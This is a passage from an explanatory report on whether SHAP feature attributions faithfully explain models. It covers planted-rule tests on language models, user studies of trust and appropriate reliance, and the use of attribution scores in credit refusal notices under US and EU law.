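Delaunay calculated these scores for the five top-ranked words in each note, using all 32 combinations of them. For the "both" rule, the scores identified the right pair and the right kind of rule every time. For the "either" rule with two words, they did so in 88% of cases. Measuring the output in log odds, which spread out probabilities close to 1, raised that rate to 98% but lowered the rate for the "both" rule to 91%.

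Another experiment tested whether the scores help predict decisions on new notes. Four other language models received a summary of the explanation, but not the rule, and predicted one small model's decisions on 55 notes. Of these notes, 30 contained only some of the code words.

| Predicting model | No explanation | SHAP scores | SHAP scores and interaction signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 80% | 80% | 98% |
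| Nimble-9B | 75% | 80% | 96% |
| Gemma4-8B | 82% | 82% | 84% |
| Tev1-4B | 80% | 82% | 80% |

All the scores in this table use log odds. Ordinary SHAP scores added little or nothing. They didn't show that one code word is not enough when the rule requires both. On the ten notes that tested this, Gemma4-31B got none right with SHAP scores alone. Interaction signs corrected this for two of the four predicting models, but the other two hardly improved. The experiment used one target model and invented rules, and it did not involve people.

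### From small models to large ones

The studies of language models used systems much smaller than the leading ones. The largest decision model in Delaunay's tests of word scores has 9 billion parameters. The Lorenz network has only three inputs, and nobody has equations that give the right answer to a question in ordinary language.

Regardless of a model's size, methods that share a formula, a background and a target can agree for those reasons alone. If the scores explain a probe or some other substitute, an analyst also has to test them on the language model before drawing conclusions about it. Words can also be redundant or depend on each other in any model, and an analyst can't tell which from single-word scores.

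Other results may not generalize. The contrast between added and deleted sentiment comes from one layer of one model, one autoencoder and one task. The advantage of log odds for "either" rules did not appear when Delaunay asked the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-4B for a one-token answer, even though the model's probabilities were just as close to 1.

Models that reason in writing before they answer are harder to test. In Delaunay's measurements, Qwen3.5-4B took about 18 seconds to reason through one question on sentence pairs. Running 512 masked versions one after another would take more than two and a half hours, and each version could produce a different chain of reasoning. Delaunay did not compute word scores for models working this way. The planted-rule test could be extended to them, since it requires only control over the instructions. Success would show that the scores can find a rule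 someone has written down, but it would be weaker evidence that they can find rules a model has learned for itself.

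## Do the explanations lead people to trust a model for good reasons?

Suppose the bank shows its SHAP scores to the loan officer who makes the final decision. The officer reads that late payments added 40 points and high debt added 30, finds this sensible and declines the loan. The scores may have increased the officer's trust in the model, but they help the bank only if the officer relies on the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Tests of faithfulness can't show whether this happens, because an officer can misread an accurate score or feel reassured by it without learning anything.

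### Trusting a model and using it well

*Reported trust* is what people say about a model in a questionnaire. *Acceptance* is whether they follow its advice, measured for example by how often the loan officer's decision matches the model's. *Understanding* is whether they know how the model behaves, which researchers often test by asking them to predict its output. *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

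Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured the last of these directly. They argue that neither trust nor agreement can replace it. An invented example shows why. The bank's model makes recommendations on 100 applications and is right about 80. The table shows how a loan officer might use the recommendations without explanations, and two ways explanations might change that.

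| | No explanation | More trusting | More discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 60 | 72 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Agreement with the model | 70% | 90% | 72% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 74 | 84 |

The more trusting officer agrees with the model far more often and makes slightly better decisions, but only because the model is usually right. This officer catches 2 of the model's 20 mistakes, down from 10. If the model were right only half the time, the same habits would reduce the number of correct decisions from about 63 to 50. The more discerning officer makes the best decisions, although their agreement with the model hardly changes. A study can distinguish these two officers only if it includes cases where the model is wrong and reports them separately.

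### Clinicians ordering blood for surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured acceptance and trust among 63 surgeons and physicians with experience of ordering blood products before operations. They made each decision before and after seeing a computer's advice. The advice came as a result only, a result with SHAP scores, or a result with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. The measure of acceptance was the *weight of advice*:

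$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{first decision}}{\text{advice} - \text{first decision}}$$

A doctor who plans to order two units of blood, sees a recommendation of six and settles on four gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it fully. The table shows the average weights by seniority, with trust scores from a questionnaire.

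| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Trust score, residents | 25.7 | 28.8 | 31.0 |
| Trust score, fellows | 27.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |
| Trust score, faculty | 24.6 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

Trust and the weight of advice both rose with SHAP and again with the clinical interpretation, but not always to the same degree. In the surgical departments, trust increased from 25.1 to 29.0 and then 30.9, while the weight of advice went from 0.48 to 0.50 and then 0.58, a change that could be due to chance. Some surgeons apparently trusted the system more without giving its advice much more weight.

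The weight of advice measures how far people move toward advice, regardless of whether it is right. A doctor who follows advice to change a dose from two units to six gets a weight of 1, whichever dose was correct. These figures are good evidence that explanations can make advice more persuasive, but they don't show whether the clinicians had good reasons to accept it.

### Why people like an explanation

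The clinical interpretation may have helped partly because of its format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with occlusion scores, which mask one feature at a time, among medical students and members of the public. Participants reported more trust in the occlusion explanations and found them easier to understand. But when the researchers took format into account, the only clear difference was between occlusion scores in text and SHAP scores in a chart. Participants probably preferred text to charts, regardless of how the scores were calculated.

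People also like explanations that match what they already believe. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many heart specialists and other health professionals supported SHAP displays and felt the scores matched their clinical experience. One said the top feature, a blood test for heart failure, was what they would have guessed. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value is, although most found the display intuitive after a short explanation.

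A familiar ranking is a good reason to trust a prediction only if wrong predictions tend to come with unfamiliar rankings. A model can overestimate a patient's risk while giving the most weight to the test a doctor would expect. A correct prediction can also come with scores that look wrong. In the earlier diabetes example, the model was right to lower its prediction after a large breakfast, but a doctor who saw the negative score for carbohydrates might well have concluded that the model was broken.

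Explanations don't always increase reported trust, either. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports written from SHAP scores increased their trust in a heart-rhythm model. But *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found no significant change in trust or understanding when health professionals saw explanations as well as the model's output. The second study is a better test because it compared responses with and without explanations, whereas the cardiologists gave their opinion of the reports.

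### More confidence, no better decisions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* is the most direct test of Shapley values. In it, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews. For each case, they decided whether there was a risk and rated their confidence. They saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they replaced masked features. All eight versions used the same layout, with a bar chart of scores and short written reasons.

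The table gives odds ratios for five of the versions, each compared with no explanation. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.58 means the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% greater.

| Version | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Counterfactual baselines | 1.02 | 1.55 |

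None of the eight versions had a statistically detectable effect on accuracy, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm, especially for interventional SHAP. The conditional, mean and counterfactual versions made people more confident in their decisions, by amounts too large to be chance, without a detectable gain in accuracy.

Conditional SHAP, which can give credit to features the model ignores, raised people's confidence the most. Interventional SHAP, the better guide to what a model relies on, had no clear effect on confidence. A bank that chose the one that made its analysts more confident would probably choose the wrong one for checking the model. Technical tests wouldn't help the bank predict its analysts' reactions, because versions that did better on standard measures, such as deletion tests, were no more likely to make people confident or to seem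 clear.

Analysts' confidence also fell much less than their accuracy as the error in the model's score grew. For the same increase in error, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, while the odds of a higher confidence rating fell by only 20%. Some of this may be because cases that are hard for the model are also hard for people, but an analyst's confidence was still a poor guide to whether the model was wrong.

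### When the advice is wrong

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians reviewed predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to go to hospital. Each clinician saw five predictions that matched the hospital's actual decision and five, included deliberately, that did not. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong, but they agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

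SHAP was the clinicians' favourite of the three explanations they saw, largely because it was simple. We can't tell whether SHAP led them to accept wrong advice, because all three explanations appeared together and nobody reviewed cases without explanations. The order of the cases may also have mattered, because the five correct predictions came first and the clinicians had time to start trusting the model before it made a mistake.

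*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without explanations, but the explanations were in ordinary language, not Shapley scores. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference consistent with chance. The participants therefore resembled the more trusting loan officer, who does better by following more of the right advice without getting better at spotting wrong advice.

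Results from online participants may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's advice without enough scrutiny, in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. This is somewhat reassuring for a bank with experienced loan officers, but it doesn't show that the scores help them.

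### Can people predict what the model will do?

An explanation might fail to improve decisions because people don't learn from it how the model works. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI whose rule the researchers had written. Participants saw a wavy line and had to predict whether the AI would label it A or B. The label depended on one short stretch of the line: it was A if the researchers had added a peak there and B if they had added a valley. Similar peaks and valleys occurred at random elsewhere, so participants needed a highlight on the line to know where to look.

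The highlights resembled the heatmaps often used to display attributions, but they were not SHAP scores. In the fully correct version, the highlight covered the stretch the AI used. In the others, the researchers shifted it so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Each participant saw only one version. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then made 20 predictions without feedback, each with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

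| Correctness of the highlight | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness clearly mattered, since people with the two least accurate versions did little better than guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the gap was 6.6 points but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of almost 15 points to a small gain. Researchers who develop explanation methods often report improvements of about this size on technical tests, and it is unclear whether users would notice them.

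Of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlights, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the rest stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The other 11 may have learned to use the highlights without working out what the AI was doing, or they may have struggled to put a visual pattern into words. Across all versions, 23 people described only the highlighting when asked about the rule, not the shape of the line.

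People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the 55% version, 37% still agreed, although their predictions were close to guesses. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with performance when the highlights were fully correct, and mostly hardly at all otherwise. A bank would learn more about whether its loan officers understand the model by having them predict its output on new applications than by asking them.

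### True details about a discriminatory model

An explanation can also mislead when everything in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It uses only race and gender, and predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time, which sounds impressive even though predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

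The researchers randomly assigned 83 people to one of three displays. Each participant judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. The simplest display gave the candidate's profile, the model's decision and some background, including the prestigious university where the developers worked. The second added accuracy statistics. The third also added charts of the candidate's grades and test scores, along with short profiles of similar candidates.

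People who saw the most detailed display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two displays. They also followed the model into more of its errors (89.3%, compared with 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the simplest display, though nobody in any group fully worked out the rule. With the simplest display, 12 of 28 people raised concerns about race or gender, and people who saw more information raised fewer such concerns.

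These displays did not include Shapley scores. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance because it would have exposed the model's reliance on race and gender. Interventional SHAP would have given nonzero scores only to those two features, and zero to grades and test scores. The experiment is therefore evidence about how irrelevant detail persuades people, and it may even support showing attributions. Testing whether attributions help would require repeating the experiment with SHAP scores and checking whether people notice the problem.

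People who want to hide a model's use of a discriminatory feature can manipulate its SHAP scores, so showing the scores would not be a complete safeguard. A loan officer who sees only the displayed scores cannot detect the manipulation.

### Turning the scores into a story

Because people tend to prefer words to charts, some developers now ask a language model to describe SHAP scores in a few sentences. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested such narratives on forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the narratives and then judged the forecasts with and without them, in place of non-expert human readers.

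The narratives did not detectably improve the judges' accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, the judges estimated how far each forecast was from the true value. They were right 45.0% of the time with the SHAP scores and other data alone, and 47.9% when they also had a narrative, a difference well within chance. The researchers then swapped the narratives so that each described the wrong week. Accuracy was 45.8%, and the judges were about as confident with the mismatched narratives (3.90 on a five-point scale) as with the right ones (3.95). Their confidence without any narrative was 3.81. The difference between mismatched narratives and none fell just short of statistical significance, but the similar ratings for mismatched and correct narratives suggest that having text to read affected the judges' confidence more than its content did.

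In another task, the researchers made some forecasts unreliable by altering their input data and asked the judges to flag those forecasts. The judges had the SHAP scores throughout.

| | No narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable forecasts flagged | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Reliable forecasts flagged by mistake | 5.0% | 1.7% |

Lukassen and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the narratives halved the detection of bad forecasts. False alarms also fell, as the second row shows, so the judges seem to have become less suspicious of all forecasts rather than worse at telling good ones from bad. This could still harm a bank, because missing a bad forecast usually matters more than making an unnecessary check.

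The narratives described the scores accurately, and the scores described how the forecasting model responded to the altered data. Even so, a clear account of how the model reached a bad forecast made that forecast look reasonable. The same could happen with human readers, but an experiment on two language models can't show whether it does or how large the effect would be.

### The favourable evidence

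When clinicians compare types of explanation, they often like attributions best. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians predictions from a model that estimates a patient's risk of death or transfer to intensive care. Each prediction came with an attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule listing conditions that were enough for the prediction. After each explanation, the clinicians rated whether it had increased their trust and understanding, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

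| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Average changes to the clinician's own ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The last row is the most interesting because it records what the clinicians did. Before seeing any explanation, they ranked the five features they considered most important for the patient's risk, and they could revise the ranking after each explanation. They made the most revisions after seeing attributions. But the attribution displays averaged 5.6 features and the other two averaged 3.8, so clinicians may have made more changes because they had more features to consider.

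The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, not SHAP, although the two usually look alike to a reader. Brown and colleagues had no group without explanations and did not test wrong predictions. All five patients were at high risk, so a clinician who trusted the model completely would have done well. The study supports offering attributions to clinicians who want them, but it doesn't show that the clinicians' extra trust was justified.

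*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations for medical images. Of the 33 assessments that measured trust explicitly, 24 found an increase, 7 were mixed, 1 found no effect and 1 found a decrease. Such consistent results are hard to dismiss, even though about 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias and the median study involved only ten clinicians. Most of the explanations were attributions, usually heatmaps. Of the 101 uses of an explanation method, only 9 were of SHAP.

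The review also lists 23 of 34 assessments as showing better clinical decisions. This is not clear evidence of appropriate reliance, because some of those studies compared explained advice with no advice at all, and the predictions may account for part of the improvement. One of the better studies measured the effects of predictions and explanations separately. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with heatmaps added, which was not a significant further improvement. In another study, 45 emergency physicians used a model with heatmaps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses.

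### Which explanations help people catch mistakes?

Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. According to Ud Din and colleagues, both studies that found a benefit tested designs intended to prevent uncritical acceptance. One design used example-based explanations and added friction to the decision, and it also raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other presented contrasting explanations.

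The negative results came from the study by Bergomi and colleagues and from a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, in which more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. Explaining an AI's fairness doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) gave 48 people such explanations for an AI that advised on parole. They agreed with the AI 56.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% without the explanations, and the difference was not significant.

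There is evidence that attributions raise people's reported trust in a model and their sense of understanding it, and that they make some groups more likely to accept its advice. The experiment by Baer and colleagues suggests that accurate highlights can also help some people predict a simple model's output. The clearest gains in resisting wrong advice came from two studies that used other kinds of explanation to try to make clinicians question the model. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit for SHAP scores in a controlled comparison, so a bank that relies on its loan officers to catch the model's mistakes should test them on applications the model gets wrong.

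## Can the scores justify a decision to a customer, a patient or a regulator?

Besides convincing its loan officers, a bank may have to explain to an applicant why it refused a loan, and to a regulator why it should be using the model at all. The usual defence is that the model can be trusted because its top features are late payments and debt, which any lender would look at. Hospitals can defend a model in the same way when its top features are tests a doctor would order.

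### What the argument from sensible features assumes

The argument needs four premises that people seldom state:

- The scores show which features the model relies on.
- A model that relies on sensible features uses them soundly.
- The reviewer can tell which features are sensible.
- The cases the reviewer checked resemble the cases to come.

The list of top features can look reasonable when any one of these is false. For example, if the bank's model penalises older applicants but the bank compares each applicant with someone of the same age, age gets a score of zero. The reviewer sees only late payments and debt, and has to ask about the baseline to discover that anything is missing.

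Even an accurate list shows little about how the model uses the features. The earlier model 10 + 80L + 70D − 80LD gives the declined applicant the same scores as the bank's formula, but it predicts a higher risk if the applicant pays off the debt. A reviewer with only the scores couldn't tell the two models apart.

Reviewers can also misjudge which explanations are sensible. In the earlier diabetes example, a model that used only glucose would have an explanation that every doctor expects. A model that also accounts for the patient's large breakfast gives a better estimate, but its negative score for carbohydrates looks absurd. A doctor who chose the model whose explanation looked more sensible would choose the less accurate one.

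In lending, the risk is more often that a harmful feature looks harmless. The Federal Reserve has warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Most loan officers would consider both kinds of record relevant. The earlier model that adds 20 points for a career break uses only employment history, yet it gives women 8 more points than men on average.

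The last premise fails when the review misses the cases that matter. Only 5 of the 100 applicants have both late payments and high debt, so a reviewer who picks ten files at random has a 58% chance of seeing none of them. With the clean record as baseline, the other explanations show 20 points for late payments or 10 for debt, and the reviewer would not learn that having both adds an extra 40. The premise can also fail when the population changes. If the bank starts lending to students who have never borrowed, the formula treats their empty records as clean ones, and the explanations don't reveal the problem.

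A strange list of top features is more informative than a sensible one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a reviewer thinks a model has a 70% chance of being sound, and that sensible top features appear for 95% of sound models and 70% of faulty ones. A sensible list then raises the chance to 76%, while a strange list lowers it to 28%. Checking the top features is therefore a reasonable way to catch some bad models, such as one that predicts default from an account number, but passing the check is weak evidence that a model is good.

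### Turning scores into reasons for a refusal

American lenders must give declined applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, even if nobody doubts the model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require this. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that a lender can't just say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

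To explain a refusal with SHAP, a lender can compute the applicant's SHAP scores, keep the features that pushed towards refusal, group the related ones and translate the largest into phrases such as "delinquent credit obligations". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues the rule, doesn't require any particular method. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two methods that the agency accepts for credit scoring systems. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum needed to pass, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

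For a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor, these methods give the same numbers as interventional SHAP. If the total is a sum of terms gⱼ(xⱼ), then the applicant's shortfall on factor j is

$$\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)] - g_j(x_j) = -\phi_j$$

where the average is over the comparison group and φⱼ is the Shapley value with that group as background data. The minus sign appears because high scores on a scorecard are good. So lenders were in effect computing Shapley values for scorecards long before SHAP, and the choice of comparison group is the choice of baseline.

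The bank's formula isn't a scorecard because it has an interaction, but the same two groups can still serve as the background. Suppose again that the bank approves risk scores below 30. The applicants who only just pass are those with high debt alone, who score 20.

| Comparison group | Late payments | High debt | Reasons the bank would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 60 | 0 | Late payments |
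| All 100 applicants | 35 | 29 | Late payments, high debt |

The group that only just passed gives the more useful answer. Debt makes no difference to the bank's decision at this limit, so an applicant who read both reasons and paid off only the debt would be refused again. But the bureau accepts either group for scorecards, and any other method with "substantially similar" results, so a bank could probably defend either list.

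The commentary also requires a lender's reasons to relate only to factors the system actually scored. This makes conditional SHAP a poor choice, because it can give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use. For the career-break model, it could lead a bank to name gender as a reason for refusing a woman credit. That would misdescribe the formula and look like an admission of illegal discrimination.

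The lender also can't leave out a principal reason. Suppose a larger model has five debt fields that score 6 points each and four unrelated features that score 8 each. The bureau advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so a lender might send the top four and omit debt, even though the debt fields together account for 30 points. The lender can avoid this by grouping the debt fields before ranking the features.

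Sometimes the SHAP scores do not belong in the notice. If the bank automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. If an application passes the model and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

When SHAP samples background rows at random, two runs can produce different top reasons for the same applicant. Fixing the random seed makes the reasons in a notice reproducible, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

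Even a lender that solves all these problems has to tell the applicant fairly little. The bureau doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can list "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short. SHAP gives the lender more detail than the notice needs, but much of the legal risk comes from how the lender chooses the comparison group and words the notice.

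### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two statements about complex models. One of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), states that creditors must still give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains that this covers models too opaque for the lender itself to understand.

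The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on Regulation B's sample forms, which list common ones, if it wasn't accurate. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be an inadequate reason, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because of income. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, and the lender might need to name the type of shop or goods. A notice can therefore be inadequate even when the SHAP score is correct, if someone translates the feature into a familiar phrase.

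In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which covered 67 guidance documents. The bureau gave general reasons, including a wish to reduce both compliance burdens and its own enforcement work, and made no specific criticism of the two circulars. It said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that in the meantime it would not prioritise action against firms that departed from the guidance.

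Lenders must still give specific reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own. The commentary also still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, even when the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. A lender would therefore still find it hard to argue that its model was too complex to explain. The bureau is less likely to enforce the duty, but state attorneys general and other regulators can also bring cases.

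Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a Circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, with much the same message as the 2022 circular. Neither the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page nor the log in its *Recent updates* mentions the new circular. The log may not cover circulars, so the document may still exist, but a lender shouldn't rely on it without finding the original.

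### Explanations under European law

European law requires an explanation closer to what the applicant wants to know. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged the customer's finances too weak in an automated assessment. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

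The court held that the person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

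A list of SHAP scores alone would probably not be enough to justify a decision. "Late payments 40, high debt 30" shows a loan applicant which data mattered to the risk score, but not what different data would have done. The bank could instead write: "You scored 80, and we approve scores below 30. Without the late payments you would have scored 20, and we would have approved the loan. Without the high debt you would have scored 30, and we would still have refused it." The bank can get those numbers by running the model twice, without computing Shapley values. If the model has several hundred features, SHAP scores could still help the bank choose which changes to try first.

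Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those used for emergency triage. Most diagnostic software is classed as high-risk under the Act's product-safety rules instead, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems classed that way, so many patients would have to rely on other laws.

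A list of scores might help with the "main elements", but it doesn't explain the system's role. The applicant would also need to know where the limit was, whether a loan officer made the final decision, and whether the officer could overrule the model. The GDPR right concerns automated decisions, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

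Article 86 has probably applied since August 2026. The European Union's 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, which for credit scoring now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, and provisions that the amendment did not postpone began to apply on the original date, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a lender could still argue that the right to an explanation has no practical effect until the rules for those systems begin. A bank that wants to avoid this argument can prepare the explanation now.

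### What a bank supervisor might accept instead

Regulators have a broader concern than one refusal, since a bad model can damage a bank as well as its customers. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, considered what supervisors should do about models that nobody can fully explain. They list five weaknesses of the available methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations:

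- Explanations may not match how the model reached its decision.
- Small changes in the input can produce very different explanations.
- Explanations may not hold for a wider population.
- There is no accepted way to check that an explanation is correct or complete.
- Misleading explanations can look plausible.

They still see a use for the methods. A single method may not be informative enough for a complex model, so they suggest that supervisors might require several, suited to different audiences. For ordinary customers they favour counterfactuals, such as telling someone that their mortgage would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. However, methods that share a formula and a baseline can agree and still be wrong.

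Under existing rules, banks must rate their models by risk. A model that is hard to explain gets a higher rating and must then meet stricter demands for explanation, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call "somewhat ironic". The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a model bought from an outside supplier as unfit for purpose if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it. American regulators, by contrast, have revised their guidance since the paper appeared, and Burlingham's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* describes the new version as more flexible.

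The paper's main proposal is a conditional waiver. A supervisor could allow a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards. These include continuous monitoring, tighter control of data, human oversight, and frequent tests, some by third parties, of whether outputs stay consistent. The bank might also need *circuit breakers*, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions, and a plan for withdrawing it quickly if it proves faulty.

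The researchers suggest letting banks use their own models to calculate required capital only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter *output floor*, which limits how far a bank's model can reduce its requirement. The Basel III international rules set this floor at 72.5%. If the standard rules put a bank's risk-weighted assets at 100 billion and the bank's model puts them at 60 billion, the floor raises the figure to 72.5 billion.

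The most convincing safeguards are floors and circuit breakers, which limit the damage even if nobody understands the model. Human oversight is less convincing, because the clinicians in earlier experiments often accepted wrong predictions. Consistency tests can miss a model that is wrong in the same way every time. The waiver also depends on proof that the complex model performs much better, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view that complex models don't always predict more accurately. I think the proposal is right to justify a model by its performance, which explanations can't establish.

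### A record of how the bank calculated the scores

When a bank does use SHAP, a regulator should be able to see what the numbers mean. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions, on the principle that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The checklist asks researchers to state five choices that can determine the result:

| Choice | Question | Answer for the declined loan |
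|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Its value comes from other applicants, without regard to the features kept (interventional SHAP) |
| Reference | Compared with what? | All 100 applicants, whose average score is 16 |
| Path | Along what route from the reference to the applicant? | Not applicable; needed for Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as close to the applicant's? | Not applicable; needed for LIME |
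| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | Not applicable; needed for layer-wise relevance propagation |

With the first two answers, someone who has the model and the data can reproduce the loan's scores of 35 for late payments and 29 for debt.

A bank would also need to record that the scores explain the risk score of 80, not the refusal, because debt gets 29 points but doesn't affect the decision. It should record that the calculation used every group of features and every background row or, for a larger model, how many it sampled and how much the scores varied. It should also report the 40-point interaction, which the two scores don't show, and state that the scores don't show what causes default.

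Such a record lets others challenge an explanation. For instance, an auditor who sees that the bank matched the baseline to each applicant's age can ask the bank to recompute the scores with a different baseline. But a bank could complete the record honestly for a model that raises applicants' predicted risk when they pay off their debts, so the auditor still has to test the model.

### Evidence about the model's decisions

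To justify using a model, a bank has to show that its decisions are accurate enough and that its mistakes don't fall unfairly on some groups. Explanations of individual decisions can't show either. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and 800 in each group would repay.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Refused, although they would repay | 160 | 80 |
| Share of good applicants refused | 20% | 10% |

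The notices for all 240 of these refusals could accurately list the same two reasons, late payments and high debt. Someone would have to compare the groups to see the difference.

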